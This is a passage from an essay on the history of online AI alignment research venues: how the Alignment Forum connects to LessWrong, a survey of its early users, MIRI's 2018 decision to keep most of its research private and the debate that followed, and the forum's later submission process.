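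The EA Forum moved to the same code that autumn. The Centre for Effective Altruism had taken over the site at Ryan Carey's request, and the forum's old software was due to reach end of life in 2018. A commenter on *Welcome to the new forum* (2018) thanked the LessWrong team for the code and for help with the move. The EA Forum kept its own users and posts, so its discussions remained separate from LessWrong's.

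### How the Alignment Forum works

The forum's team put the number of people working on alignment at 50 to 100, and thought no existing site was set up for them to talk to each other. Research blogs such as OpenAI's and DeepMind's weren't built for discussion. On the sites that were, writers couldn't be sure what their readers already knew. But the team also wanted a public place where new people could learn and prove themselves, so it connected the two sites:

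- Members post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum, and the software copies everything to LessWrong.
- Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment on the copy.
- Members can promote a LessWrong post or comment, which makes it appear on the Alignment Forum too.
- LessWrong shows two scores for each post, comment and user. One combines the votes from both sites, while the other counts only votes from the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum shows only its own.

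The separate score addresses an old weakness of LessWrong, where most voters couldn't check a proof. A post that amateurs love and specialists distrust now gets a high score on LessWrong and a low one on the forum. The forum's team called this kind of rating a form of peer review. That overstates its rigor, because a referee has to read the whole paper and explain the verdict, while a member can vote after skimming the introduction. Many members work on machine learning and may be no better than a LessWrong reader at checking a theorem in logic.

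Suppose the student who needed two Likes on IAFF in 2015 tries again in November 2018. She reads a researcher's post on LessWrong and explains her idea in a comment. Everyone can see it immediately, and other amateurs can answer. If a member promotes it, it appears on the Alignment Forum, where she can reply to the researchers who discuss it and, from then on, vote. If members keep promoting her work and voting for it, the software recommends her to the moderators as a possible member.

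| | IAFF, 2015 | Alignment Forum, 2018 | Alignment Forum, from August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a newcomer starts | Submits a link to work on another site | Posts or comments on LessWrong | Does the same, or submits directly to the forum |
| Who can see it at first | The newcomer and members | Everyone | Everyone |
| What puts it in front of forum readers | Two members' Likes | One member's promotion | Promotion, or approval by reviewers |
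| What happens if the experts aren't interested | The public never sees it | It stays on LessWrong | It stays on LessWrong; a rejected submission gets a short explanation |

She still depends on an expert taking an interest, but she loses much less if none does. Full membership, however, became harder to get. IAFF had promised it in return for a few good links, or perhaps one. The Alignment Forum's team expected the membership to grow rarely and slowly, and planned to let moderators from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) invite people.

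A LessWrong user hated the new "status stratification", in which members had a special mark and their own votes, and asked the developers to "hide our lack of worth from us rather than putting it in our face". IAFF had ranked people too, but most LessWrong users never visited that site. The new arrangement also brought all the mathematics back to LessWrong, and the same user, who wasn't interested in technical posts, wanted to hide them.

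Sharing software with a general blog also caused problems for mathematicians. One early tester, who wrote formulas in LaTeX, the standard mathematical typesetting system, found that editing one copy of a formula silently changed the other. IAFF had stored posts as plain text, so the tester could write in a separate program and paste in the result. The developers hesitated to add a box for LaTeX definitions because most LessWrong posts contain no mathematics. But they answered the complaints in the thread and soon added plain-text LaTeX, whereas IAFF had always been short of developer time.

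### What the first users wanted to read

During the public test, the team asked the people it had invited how often they wanted to see each kind of writing. The 34 who replied rated each kind from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all the posts they saw).

| Kind of writing | Average rating |
|---|---|
| New theory of the kind MIRI or CHAI produces | 4.4 |
| New machine learning work of the kind OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams produce | 4.2 |
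| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with an uncertain connection to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Typical forecasting of AGI | 2.2 |
| Technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

Machine learning and informal discussion scored almost as high as theory, although IAFF had restricted both. The new team had invited people from a wider range of groups, so these scores don't show that IAFF's members disliked their own rules. Forecasting, the specialty of AI Impacts, scored near the bottom, so even a shared site wouldn't cover every topic that had left LessWrong.

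The team also asked whether the connection with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant no difference, the average answer was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. Few of these researchers seemed put off by LessWrong's other subjects, though anyone who strongly objected to the site might have ignored the invitation.

Habryka's first stated goal was better introductory material, and the forum launched with three series of posts, published at about one post a day. MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* collected his proposals. Rohin Shah of CHAI compiled *Value Learning*, which included pieces by Christiano and Stuart Armstrong. Newcomers could now read both MIRI's and Christiano's ideas on one site.

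The material was still difficult. In one problem from *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take either $5 or $10. It proves that if it took the $10 it would get nothing, so it takes the $5. What it proved is true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. But it ends up with $5 less than it could have had. In *Value Learning*, Armstrong argues that behavior alone can't reveal what people want. A man who always orders fish might love fish and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible, and his orders would be the same.

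### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

On 22 November 2018, less than four weeks after the launch, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that it would keep most of its new results private. A result would stay internal unless somebody decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI had begun a new programme in 2017 to look for ways to build AI on foundations other than ordinary machine learning, and it wanted its researchers to concentrate on results instead of explanations.

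MIRI described its work as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI thought its own ideas were still confused, and compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those observations in three lines of mathematics, and MIRI saw little reason to press the notebooks on people who could wait for the equations. But the comparison works against the policy, because by MIRI's own account Maxwell found the mathematics by reading Faraday.

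A stronger reason was that ideas about safety might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI gave interval arithmetic as an example of a safe discovery. This method tracks errors by calculating with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. Interval arithmetic can't make an AI any faster, whereas probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, so it preferred to wait.

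MIRI conceded that this danger mattered less if deep learning was already close to AGI, since its theories would then have little time to influence how people built AI. Deep learning has advanced a long way since 2018 without those theories, so the secrecy probably prevented less harm than MIRI expected, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

MIRI also reported that its researchers avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, because they hadn't checked whether an idea was dangerous. At closed retreats they could think first and decide about publication later. This is plausible, and David Manheim replied on LessWrong that people working on biosecurity have a similar problem. But the evidence was the researchers' own account of their brainstorming, and only they could see the results.

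MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting people and judging their work would be harder, outsiders would offer less criticism, and MIRI would have less to show donors. Donors who fund anyone claiming to have important secrets invite fraud, but insisting on seeing results gives researchers a reason to publish something dangerous.

MIRI didn't run short of money. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) gives that year's spending as slightly over $7.4 million, more than four times MIRI's 2016 budget. MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy provided more than two-thirds of the year's support. An organization that keeps secrets can talk privately with one large donor much more easily than with hundreds of small ones.

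*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the policy on LessWrong, where readers could discuss it. Ben Pace, one of the Alignment Forum's developers, called it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building the field, but thought it made sense for an organization interested only in research progress. Donald Hobson worried that people who might join MIRI in five years would need to read its current work to find out whether they were suited to it, and he suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. Alexander Turner, the student who had won prizes for his work on side effects, was planning a dissertation on closely related problems. He understood MIRI's reasons but said it would be frustrating to duplicate results that MIRI already had.

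John Maxwell, another commenter, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. In mathematics it means finding the highest or lowest value of a function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell doubted that the two had much in common. Whether or not he was right, he could not have made this criticism of a result that was kept private. Maxwell also described a practice at NASA in which three teams write the same program independently and the system uses the majority's answer, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is an argument for research groups to work separately for a while, though they eventually have to compare answers.

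Two years later, Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't help him find out. The EA Forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* includes the complaint that, for some research areas, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or why it hadn't worked. Publishing a failure can save others from repeating it. Losing that benefit was probably the policy's greatest drawback, because the failed programme had been MIRI's largest focus for years.

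MIRI still published some of its research. In 2020 it published Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, mentored two newcomers who wrote up their work publicly. But MIRI warned that its public work didn't represent its research as a whole.

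MIRI changed strategy again in its 2024 update, putting policy and communications ahead of research because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was what the organization did best. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications team said in reply to a post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". The Alignment Forum was meant from the start to cover a wider range of research than IAFF, and it would have struggled if it had relied on MIRI for its posts.

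### Easier submissions and an old reading list

By August 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the Alignment Forum, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team's updated guide, or an average of about two posts and nine comments a day since the launch. The 34 respondents to the 2018 survey had predicted a combined rate of about one post and three comments a day. The forum had roughly 4.5 comments per post, more than twice the average for the few IAFF posts from July 2015, though the field had grown since then.

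The forum still had only 50 to 100 members who could post without review, so most of the people who had written there must have appeared because someone promoted their work. Not all of them were beginners. According to the guide, even professional alignment researchers who do "really great work" may not become members, partly because every member can decide what else appears on the forum.

That month, the team began letting nonmembers submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. Reviewers would decide within three days and give at least one sentence of explanation if they rejected it. Even with so little feedback, people would know that somebody had looked at their work. IAFF had never promised newcomers an answer. Submissions appeared on LessWrong immediately, and reviewers could take the reaction there into account.

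The team accepted that it would turn away some good work to keep the forum worth reading. A board of representatives from the main alignment organizations and some independent members oversees major decisions. Its members are the people best qualified to judge the research, but they are also likely to favor the kinds of work their own organizations do. Rejected work stays on LessWrong, so others can at least see what the reviewers turned down.

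The introductory material became outdated. The guide recommends the three original series and *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind. One reader who found the list in late 2021 took it literally and began with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*. The reader found it a confusing introduction and didn't realize for some time that there was anything else important to read. Another commenter later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI systems, and should link to another guide instead. The team agreed and offered to use a replacement paragraph if somebody sent one, so although newcomers now had a place to write, updating their introduction to the subject still depended on someone finding the time.

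LessWrong also imported Arbital's public articles in 2025, as its developers explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Yudkowsky's alignment articles kept their comments and some of their editing history, and they are now on the same site as IAFF's posts.
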